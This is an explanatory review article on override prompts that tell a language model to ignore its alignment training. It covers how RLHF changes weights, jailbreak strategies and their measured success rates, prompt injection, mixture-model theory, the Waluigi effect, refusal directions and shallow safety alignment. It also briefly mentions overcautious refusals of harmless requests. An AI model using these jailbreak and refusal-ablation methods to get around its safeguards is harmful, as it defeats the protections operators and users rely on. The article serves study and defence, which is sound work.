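# Prompts that tell a language model to suppress its alignment or human-feedback training: whether they work, and what they do to reliability

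## What human-feedback training changes, and what an "alignment layer" could mean

An override instruction is a prompt that tells a language model to ignore or suppress its safety training or the influence of human feedback. Some people who use one want an answer the chatbot has refused to give. Others suspect that it has a franker opinion than the one it gives, or are curious about the underlying model. Whether such an instruction can work depends on what there is to suppress, which depends on how developers make a chatbot.

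### From text predictor to assistant

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Write x for everything in the model's input, y for an answer of T tokens, and w for the weights. The probability of the answer is then

P(y | x, w) = P(y₁ | x, w) × P(y₂ | x, y₁, w) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}, w).

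The chatbot draws one token at a time from these probabilities and adds each to the input before drawing the next. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights w a little at a time, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The resulting base model may answer a question, or it may continue with more questions, as a quiz page would. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a recent open example, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, another 100 billion tokens of specialised data, and 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle, all before any training as an assistant.

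Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, applies the same kind of adjustment to example conversations with good answers. Human-feedback training (RLHF) comes next and works on the model's own answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations. They then collect people's rankings of different answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make answers with a high predicted reward more likely. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

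The last step usually includes a brake. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, write the quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and answers, as

R(x, y) − β · KL(π_w(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

Here R is the reward, π_w is the model's distribution over answers (the P above), and KL measures how far that distribution has moved from that of a fixed reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Zhu and colleagues study rewards that a program can check, such as whether code runs. In human-feedback training, the reward model supplies R. The reference is normally the instruction-tuned model, so the model "before RLHF", read literally, is already an assistant and differs noticeably from the base model.

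Developers now add further training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists those of several open models. OLMo 2 7B goes through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO, which adjusts the weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 8B has four stages in a different order. A user who asks for an answer "without RLHF" is asking to remove only one part of the training, and the other parts may contribute as much to a given refusal.

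### Where the training ends up

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, against 5.93 trillion for pretraining, or less than one percent. The superficial alignment hypothesis is roughly that post-training brings out abilities the base model already had. But a small amount of training data can still change a whole network, and the measurements suggest that it does, so alignment is probably not a thin layer over an unchanged base model.

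Human-feedback training adjusts a model's existing weights rather than adding a new part. InstructGPT, for example, has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its weight values. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning changed most of the weights, while preference and reinforcement training changed far fewer, about 5–30%. In the Tulu 3 models, which used DPO, 81.4% of the weights stayed the same at 8 billion parameters and 95.2% at 70 billion. The changed weights were still spread across nearly every layer and weight matrix, and the only consistent exception was the small normalisation layers.

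That changed fraction could be called the alignment layer in one sense, because when Mukherjee and colleagues froze all the other weights and repeated the DPO training, they got almost the same model back. But there are two problems with treating it as a component. First, much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register very small changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that more changes were big enough to register, most of the sparsity disappeared. With a more careful count, they found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and only 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that more than 99% of weights changed at each update in the 32-bit copy that the training program keeps for a 30-billion-parameter model. Second, the changes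 are spread across almost all of the weight tensors (the blocks into which the weights are organised). Even in the rounded copy, only 5–6% of tensors contained no change.

The other problem is that the model also uses the changed weights for its ordinary work. The training slightly changed their existing values, so deleting the weights would damage the model, and restoring the old values would require the old checkpoint.

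The changes are not spread perfectly evenly across the model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most reinforcement-learning updates in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found a more even spread. Zhu and colleagues also found that separate runs from one starting model tend to change overlapping sets of weights. Apart from the preference-trained models in Mukherjee and colleagues, most of this evidence comes from training on checkable tasks, so applying it to human feedback is partly an inference. None of these qualifications is evidence of a separable module, however.

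### What typed text can reach

A prompt changes the input x but not the parameters w, either for the person typing or for anyone else using the same model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes this distinction in its glossary of attacks on machine learning, where "query access" means being able to send inputs and receive outputs, and "model control" means being able to control the parameters. A chatbot user has query access. A memory feature may carry text from one conversation into the next, but that text is also part of x.

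Changing the prompt x can change P(y | x, w) enormously even though the weights w stay the same, which is why one set of weights can produce a sonnet or a tax explanation. A striking change in the answers is therefore poor evidence that anything in the weights has been removed. A chatbot's announcement that its alignment layer is now off is poor evidence too, because it is part of the output y, produced by those same weights.

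If "alignment layer" means the change that training made to the model's weights, a prompt cannot undo it, but can steer the model into situations where the change has less influence on the answer. Undoing the change requires access to the weights, and people with open models do this. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists further fine-tuning and direct editing of the model as a route separate from prompting.

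"Alignment layer" may instead refer to the system prompt, the text an operator places before the conversation. The system prompt is part of the input x, alongside the user's words, which cannot delete it but may outweigh it. Developers train models to give the operator's text priority over the user's, but this is a learned tendency, with no hard barrier to enforce it. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

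Users are meant to be able to override some of the behavior that the system prompt and training establish. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can. Tone, depth and format are defaults, so a chatbot should generally roast a user who asks for it. When an override instruction produces a blunter style, a plain request may therefore have had the same effect. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can displace them. A sweeping demand to drop all trained defaults might arguably count as one, even if the user wanted franker and more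 truthful answers.

The remaining candidate for an "alignment layer" is an external filter, a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. OpenAI notes that its Spec covers only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. An instruction to the main model doesn't give it control over such a filter. The filter does check the user's text, and the wording may affect the result because filters make mistakes, but a user who gets text through this way has evaded a filter that is still running.

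### Override instructions, jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's primary user writes prompts to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. MITRE lists nine common jailbreak strategies. One is the override instruction, telling the model that new instructions supersede earlier constraints. Others include assigning the model a persona, wrapping the request in fiction, disguising it by encoding or translation, and escalating over several turns. A high success rate for an elaborate jailbreak is weak evidence of what happens when a user simply tells the model to ignore its training. Many prompts combine several strategies, and in those the override sentence may contribute nothing.

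Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to its own instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The victim is the recruiter using the system, whereas an override instruction comes from the user. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, insisted that the two "are not the same thing". Usage still varies. NIST has a category of direct prompt injection, which comes from the user, and according to SC Media the security organisation OWASP defines the term broadly enough to cover a user who asks a chatbot to ignore its guardrails. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore measure a model's resistance to instructions from its user or to instructions in someone else's document, and developers train for these separately.

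### Three claims in the word "unlock"

People who say a prompt unlocks a model may mean that the model stops refusing, that it behaves like the base model again, or that it gives a truer answer that training had hidden. Any of these could be true without the others.

Refusal is the simplest behaviour to test. A tester can send the same requests to the same model many times, with and without the override instruction, and count the refusals. A good test also includes a control prompt of similar length without the override, because extra text can change behaviour whatever its content. The tester also has to read the answers, because a model may appear to comply without providing anything useful.

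Testing whether an override instruction returns an assistant to its base model requires comparing the base model, the assistant, and the assistant under the instruction on the same tasks. If the instruction works, the assistant's answers should move away from its usual ones and towards the base model's. Harmless tasks are best because refusals then don't confound the result, and they still allow measurement of traits such as the greater variety of a base model's answers. Style is a bad measure because pretraining text contains plenty of fiction about machines escaping their restraints, and an assistant can imitate it while its training is still fully in effect. Token probabilities are much harder to imitate. The test also requires the base model's weights, so open model families with a public checkpoint for each training stage are especially useful. Outsiders cannot run it on a closed product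 whose base model is unavailable.

Testing the claim about truth requires questions with known answers, and preferably a model whose developers trained it to withhold them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found such models among Chinese open-weight systems, as they report in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. These models often refuse to answer or state falsehoods about subjects like the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 test questions, paired them with more than 1,500 checked facts, took ten answers per question, and counted how many facts each answer stated or contradicted.

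Fine-tuning showed that one Qwen3 model had hidden knowledge of censored topics. Over ten answers, it gave 26% of the facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning on general honesty data unrelated to those topics. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but some methods that changed only the input also helped considerably, such as placing example questions and truthful answers before the real question. Unrelated chat examples helped too, so part of the gain probably came from disrupting the censorship rather than from appealing to honesty. No method removed all the false answers.

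These results don't justify conclusions about chatbots in general, because Casademunt and colleagues chose models that suppress a specific body of facts, and selected questions on which one of those models did badly. Ordinary human-feedback training does not necessarily hide anything comparable. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of base and post-trained models. They found factual knowledge stored in nearly the same places, and a nearly unchanged internal direction separating true statements from false ones. The direction associated with refusal did differ. This is consistent with a model that has learned to decline some requests while drawing on much the same facts as before. If so, its default answer to an ordinary factual question already uses what it knows. The base model is also a questionable standard of truth, since its training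 rewards likely text, including widely repeated errors.

### What "reliable" refers to

A prompt is reliable in one sense if it works every time. Because a model's answers are sampled at random, a screenshot of one success can't show this. Testing it requires running the prompt repeatedly and reporting how often it works. It also matters how success is measured. Casademunt and colleagues report both the quality of a single answer and what an interrogator can piece together from ten, and a method may look better on one measure than on the other.

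Reliability can also mean that the model's answers are correct and that its confidence matches how often it is right (its calibration). A prompt could prevent every refusal and still produce only wrong answers. If the judge checked only for compliance, that prompt would have a perfect attack success rate, the usual measure in jailbreak research.

The word can also describe the product, meaning whether a user or operator can predict what it will do next week or on an unusual request. That depends on more than the weights. MITRE notes that providers keep updating their guardrails against new jailbreak prompts, so a prompt that works may stop working without notice. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match its Spec, partly because training can never cover every situation and partly because a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently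 in a new setting. An override instruction is fairly likely to create such a setting.

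## Theoretical reasons why a prompt can change trained behaviour without removing it

### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two causes. Developers train a chatbot towards several goals at once (competing objectives), and their safety examples cover only some of the inputs it will receive (mismatched generalisation).

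Competing objectives arise because the same model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to stay within safety rules. Usually one answer satisfies all three. A jailbreak creates a case where refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. Wei and colleagues don't expect larger models to fix this, because the conflict is in the training objective. InstructGPT's objective, for example, combines the reward and the brake described earlier with a penalty for poor prediction of pretraining text.

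Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety examples never included, and answer it like any other. More capable models can be more vulnerable to this. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, while GPT-4 answered 34%, compared with 3% when the requests were in plain text.

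Some prompts were reversed as a control. GPT-4 answered eight of 32 harmful requests (25%) under a list of rules about how to phrase the answer, and none under the opposite rules. The difference is small, but it suggests that the content of the rules mattered.

When a model's training objectives compete, an override instruction has some force simply because it is an instruction. The tendency to obey users is weak in base models and comes mostly from post-training, so a model that complies with an order to ignore its post-training is still relying on part of that training.

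Gaps in the coverage of safety training help an override instruction much less, because a plain request to ignore safety rules is among the most familiar jailbreaks and developers can easily train against it. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site. On GPT-4 they worked for 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of the requests. On Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, three never worked and the other worked for 9%. Claude even refused a harmless control request when it was placed inside these prompts. Other methods still worked on Claude, at least one of them on every request, so the training had dealt with one family of prompts but not others.

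Whether an instruction works also depends on its source. The role-play prompt that never worked on GPT-4 as a user message worked for 53% of requests as the system prompt.

A weakness of this account is that it fits almost any jailbreak after the fact. It also doesn't predict how much text a jailbreak needs. Researchers who use it disagree about which objectives compete. Wei and colleagues set pretraining and instruction-following against safety, whereas *Blind Compliance* (2026) sets base training and safety against the disposition to follow users, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sets helpfulness against safety. Wei and colleagues call their confirmation of the account indirect because they had no access to the models' weights, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons safeguards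 fail as insufficiently understood.

### The model as a mixture of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, do derive a length. They assume that the model's distribution over text, before any prompt, is a mixture

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the initial weight of the ill-behaved one. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. Two further conditions apply:

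- After every possible prompt, the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ.
- Each further sentence drawn from P₋ is, on average, more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a log ratio of more than β. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the training objective described earlier.)

Under these conditions, for any small ε > 0, there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

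sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only a little. For the Llama models they studied, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18–30 and β at 5–20. Taking log 1/α = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a component with an initial weight of about one in 485 million takes over within five sentences.

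The same framework covers system prompts and conversations. The prompt length guaranteed to work grows roughly in proportion to the length of a system prompt that encourages good behaviour. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to type more in total than they would in a single message.

It would be easy to read this as a proof that override instructions work, but the prompt in the proof is not a command. It is a passage drawn from P₋ itself. For the trait of disagreeableness, that means a run of disagreeable statements. After a prompt s, the weight of the bad component is

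α P₋(s) / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)],

so s has to be far more probable under P₋ than under P₊. An override instruction describes a behaviour without displaying it, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such text. Nor does it guarantee anything about the base model, because P₋ is defined by bad behaviour and not by the stage of training it came from.

The assumption that P₋ stays bad after every prompt is also very strong and may fail, since a real "unrestricted" mode might start refusing again halfway through a conversation. The mixture assumption is not restrictive, because any distribution can be split into two parts. Nobody can extract the true components, so Wolf and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. Llama 2 13B chat then began misbehaving after about three sentences, as their fitted values implied. The guarantee covers only the next sentence,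 and it no longer holds if training reduces α to exactly zero.

Training might alter the components as well as their weights. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by fitting a similar model to how language models pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that alignment had lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour but left it just as learnable from examples, which favours the mixture picture. In small models trained on artificial data, however, light fine-tuning left the components mostly unchanged, while heavier fine-tuning altered them too.

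### A worked example

Suppose a model has an "unrestricted" component with prior odds of 1 to 999, and each sentence of a prompt is three times as likely under that component as under the default one. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds by three.

| Sentences | Odds of the unrestricted component | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 27 : 999 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 243 : 999 | 0.20 |
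| 6 | 729 : 999 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 2,187 : 999 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 59,049 : 999 | 0.98 |

The behaviour hardly changes over the first several sentences of the prompt, then changes quickly. A prompt of around six or seven sentences would sometimes produce one behaviour and sometimes the other. The default component always remains, and the odds return to 1 to 999 in a new conversation.

Developers could make the unrestricted component nine times rarer, but the user could offset that with only two more sentences. Changing what the wording is evidence for would work much better. If training makes each override sentence three times as likely under the refusing component as under the unrestricted one, the same seven sentences lower the odds of the unrestricted component to about 1 in 2.2 million, and adding more lowers them further. Claude v1.3's refusal of a harmless request inside a role-play prompt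 looks like an example of this reversal. The model would still be vulnerable to wording that the training didn't cover, which is another case of mismatched generalisation.

The example makes the user's task look too easy because it treats the sentences as independent evidence. Seven ways of telling a model that it is free probably add little to one. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a more realistic version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions in character, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The log odds of the character grew more slowly than the number of examples. If they grew with the square root of that number, for instance, it would take 49 sentences to provide as much evidence as seven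 independent ones.

The formula predicted the model's answers on held-out data, including the sudden change in behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that something like what the table describes happens when a prompt contains many demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about override instructions, which usually contain no demonstrations.

### Characters and their opposites

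A model trained on human writing has presumably learned many more than two components. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot's answers are roughly a character's lines in a story. The idea is older than their essay, and measurements inside models give it some support.

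On this account, an override instruction becomes part of the story, and the model continues with whatever the character would plausibly do next. The character might decline, play along, or become the liberated machine of science fiction. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words that implied a secret goal, and the model filled in paperclip-making, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. A chatbot that "confesses" its hidden views after an override instruction may also be drawing on such writing.

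The essay also reports results that a model that only continued stories would not produce. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no chat format and no Assistant in the text, it always changed the subject. In another test, it completed a user's sentence about a coin flip that would decide between a task it tended to prefer and a harmful one. In one version, it gave the result leading to the preferred task a probability of 88% and the other result 1%, while its base model typically gave about even odds. So some effects of training extend to text outside the Assistant's own lines, and a prompt that displaced the Assistant could leave them in place.

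Other work from 2026 complicates the picture in which a prompt simply picks another character from a fixed cast:

- *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, even when the fine-tuning data consists only of third-person stories. This supports the link between the Assistant and other characters, but here the change is in the weights.
- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which can make them behave badly in general. Part of the damage was to the ability to keep characters apart, and a switch to a ready-made villain could not explain it.
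- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) put a persona and its values into the pretraining data. The finished assistant cited principles that the post-training examples had left out. In a model like this, even a full return to the base model would not remove the values. Matching the post-training data to the persona reduced misaligned behaviour, but improved resistance to jailbreaks much less, so resistance probably depends on more than having the right character.

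A stronger version of the persona account predicts that training would make override instructions work more easily. Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi, claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to evoke the exact opposite. One reason is that rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Another is that specifying a character takes a lot of information, but specifying its opposite takes only a little more, because the traits are just reversed. Stories also tend to pair a hero with a matching antagonist.

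Nardo also conjectured that models drift towards the opposite character and stay there. The argument was that a polite line is consistent with both a polite character and a villain pretending to be polite, while a villainous line rules out the polite character. Commenters pointed out an error in this argument. Suppose the good character always outputs A, and the bad one outputs A or B with equal probability. Then every A is two-to-one evidence for the good character, and starting from even odds, the chance of ever seeing a B approaches only 50%. Others replied that a model can take only a limited amount of text into account. With ten outputs in view, the probability of the bad character can't fall below 1 in 1,025, so a long enough run would eventually produce a B. This is correct but matters little for a model that can take in much more text, because with 100 outputs in view the minimum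 is around 1 in 10³⁰. Nardo conceded that the switch is not inevitable.

It is also unclear how human-feedback training would strengthen a hidden villain. If the villain behaves just like the hero throughout training, both get the same rewards, so the rewards don't favour either. A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, argues that when a simple property and its opposite are both already present in the data, training for the property doesn't make the opposite easier to evoke. Refusing and complying seem to be such a pair.

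Wolf and colleagues' estimates of β give some support to Nardo's view. For two behaviours, β was about five times higher in a human-feedback-trained model than in a pretrained one. Training may therefore make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each sentence of it in the prompt shifts the model further towards it. To keep the required prompt from getting shorter, log 1/α would also have to rise fivefold, which would mean the bad behaviour's weight α falling from, for example, 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. The estimates use stand-ins for the model's actual components, and Wolf and colleagues leave open whether training shortens the required prompt.

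Even if the Waluigi effect is real, it doesn't imply that a prompt undoes training. The opposite of the Assistant is still defined by reference to the Assistant. A base model has no particular tendency to rebel, and would just as readily continue a recipe or a legal notice. An answer from the opposite character is also likely to err towards whatever sounds forbidden.

### Whether tuning only selects a style

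In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) state the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. If so, a prompt might seem more likely to succeed in suppressing alignment training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 chosen examples, with no human-feedback training. In a comparison on 300 prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. Only 13 of the training examples concerned harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

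Even if refusing is a style that 13 examples can teach, it doesn't follow that a sentence in a prompt can switch it off. Zhou and colleagues taught the style by changing the weights over repeated passes through the data, and the ease of doing that is little evidence of what a prompt can do to the finished model. Prompts can work in the other direction. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* cites research in which a carefully designed prompt made a base model follow instructions. This is possible because the base model was trained on many helpful exchanges and can produce similar text. For a prompt to restore the base model's behaviour, the tuned model would have to retain the base model's whole distribution, with enough probability for a prompt to bring it back, and that isn't part of the hypothesis.

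The same paper makes the question more precise by defining the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. A prompt counts as a program, and so does a set of weight changes. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available. But the short programs the paper highlights, which performed strongly on some of its tasks, are 151 kilobytes, about 250 times the size of a 100-word override instruction. The paper tested mathematics, translation and instruction following. It didn't test "answer as the base model would", though one could treat that as another task and look for the shortest prompt that gets the tuned model to do it.

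The hypothesis is also disputed. Critics cited in the paper found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training, which is hard to explain if post-training only teaches the model which format to use. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early experiments showed that superficial methods can achieve some alignment but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

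Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives no reason to expect that undoing the tuning would make answers truer, because the Assistant and the base model would have nearly the same knowledge.

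## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine what it computes while producing an answer, and how that changes when a jailbreak works.

### Reading activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can affect the output only by changing the activations.

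A model's activations at one token and layer form a vector, h. A direction is a vector v with the same number of entries, scaled to length 1, and the dot product h · v measures how strongly the activations point that way. To find a direction for a concept, researchers often average the activations on texts that contain it and subtract the average on texts that don't. Alternatively, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add or remove a direction while the model is running (steering) and see whether its behaviour changes.

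### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

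They also examined one jailbreak prompt, an optimised string of characters that they attached to 128 harmful requests to the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with a random string of the same length, but the jailbreak string reduced its activity to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the model that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful request, but now drew mostly on the added string. The prompt kept the refusal mechanism from responding but did not remove it. This is only one string and one small model, and such strings are usually meaningless to people, so a plain-language instruction may work differently.

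Erasing the refusal direction comes closest to switching off alignment, but it doesn't remove alignment as a whole. Arditi and colleagues made the change permanent by editing the weights. Scores on knowledge and mathematics hardly moved, and the models' chat personality did not change in preliminary tests. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark with questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The drop is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if refusals hid truer answers.

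### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. According to their post of the same title, activations at the last token of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows the request, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

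To test whether the two directions have different causal effects, the researchers asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at no, although the same steering makes a model refuse ordinary requests. A reader questioned whether a direction that produces words like "no" and "sorry" represents declining to help, and the researchers agreed that it may represent something shallower.

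Jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but with some of them the harmfulness signal stayed high, so the model complied with a request it still represented as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between the two signals in five model families, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These findings count against the idea that a jailbroken model no longer distinguishes the requests it was trained to refuse from harmless ones. They don't prove that the safety training is still active, since a base model may also make this distinction.

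### One switch or many

Later work found more than one direction for refusal too. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between answering fewer harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones.

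If all jailbreaks work the same way inside the model, a probe trained to predict success for some attacks should also predict it for others. To test this, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models. Their probes predicted success from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For attack methods included in the probes' training, accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

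The researchers then held out one of the ten most successful methods at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out method was mostly under 70%, ranging from 41% to 79% depending on the model and the type of probe. The best results came from Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

The features that the probes found affected behaviour. Steering with the best type of probe, which can capture non-linear patterns, raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, or lowered it to 5%. Steering with simple linear directions had a much weaker effect, raising compliance to 28% or lowering it to 15%.

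These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues. Refusal may depend on a narrow set of directions that someone with access to the weights can block, while different prompts affect those directions in different ways. There may also be a universal feature that the probes did not detect, as Kirch and colleagues point out. But on present evidence, the success of one kind of jailbreak does not reliably predict the success of another, even on the same model.

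### The first few words

Refusals tend to open in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) started base models' answers with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1–16.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0–14.1% for Gemma-7B, depending on the phrase. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make them start one.

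Qi and colleagues measured, token by token, how much the aligned model's predictions on prewritten harmful answers differed from those of its base model. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When given enough of a harmful answer to continue, the aligned models produced harmful content more than half the time.

Deep into a harmful answer, the aligned model's probabilities are close to the base model's, which gives some support to the idea that base-model behavior can return. But they are close however the answer began, and a chatbot user normally can't write the opening of the reply. An override instruction would have to make the model produce that opening itself. The measurement also covers only harmful text, so it doesn't show that training in tone, format or helpfulness is equally shallow.

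The likely cause is the training data, since human-written example answers rarely begin by complying with a harmful request and then refuse. Human-feedback training uses the model's own answers, so a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to learn from. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that later tokens get a weaker training signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that common training methods mainly change the early tokens.

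Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect of safety training deeper into the response and often made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and found that, between tokens 20 and 100, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) described the safety training of current models as shallow, but it relies on the 2024 work for this claim. Without the base models, outsiders can't tell how deep the training goes in the newest commercial products.

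### Drift away from the Assistant

Post-training instils more than refusal. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a project with Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tried to measure the whole default persona of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average across the roles. The default persona was almost at one end of the main dimension on which the roles differed.

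Jailbreaks that assign a persona move the model away from the Assistant end of the axis. In tests with 1,100 such prompts, 65.3–88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Keeping the activations from falling below the Assistant's typical level on the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. So the model's position on the axis is at least part of the reason these jailbreaks work.

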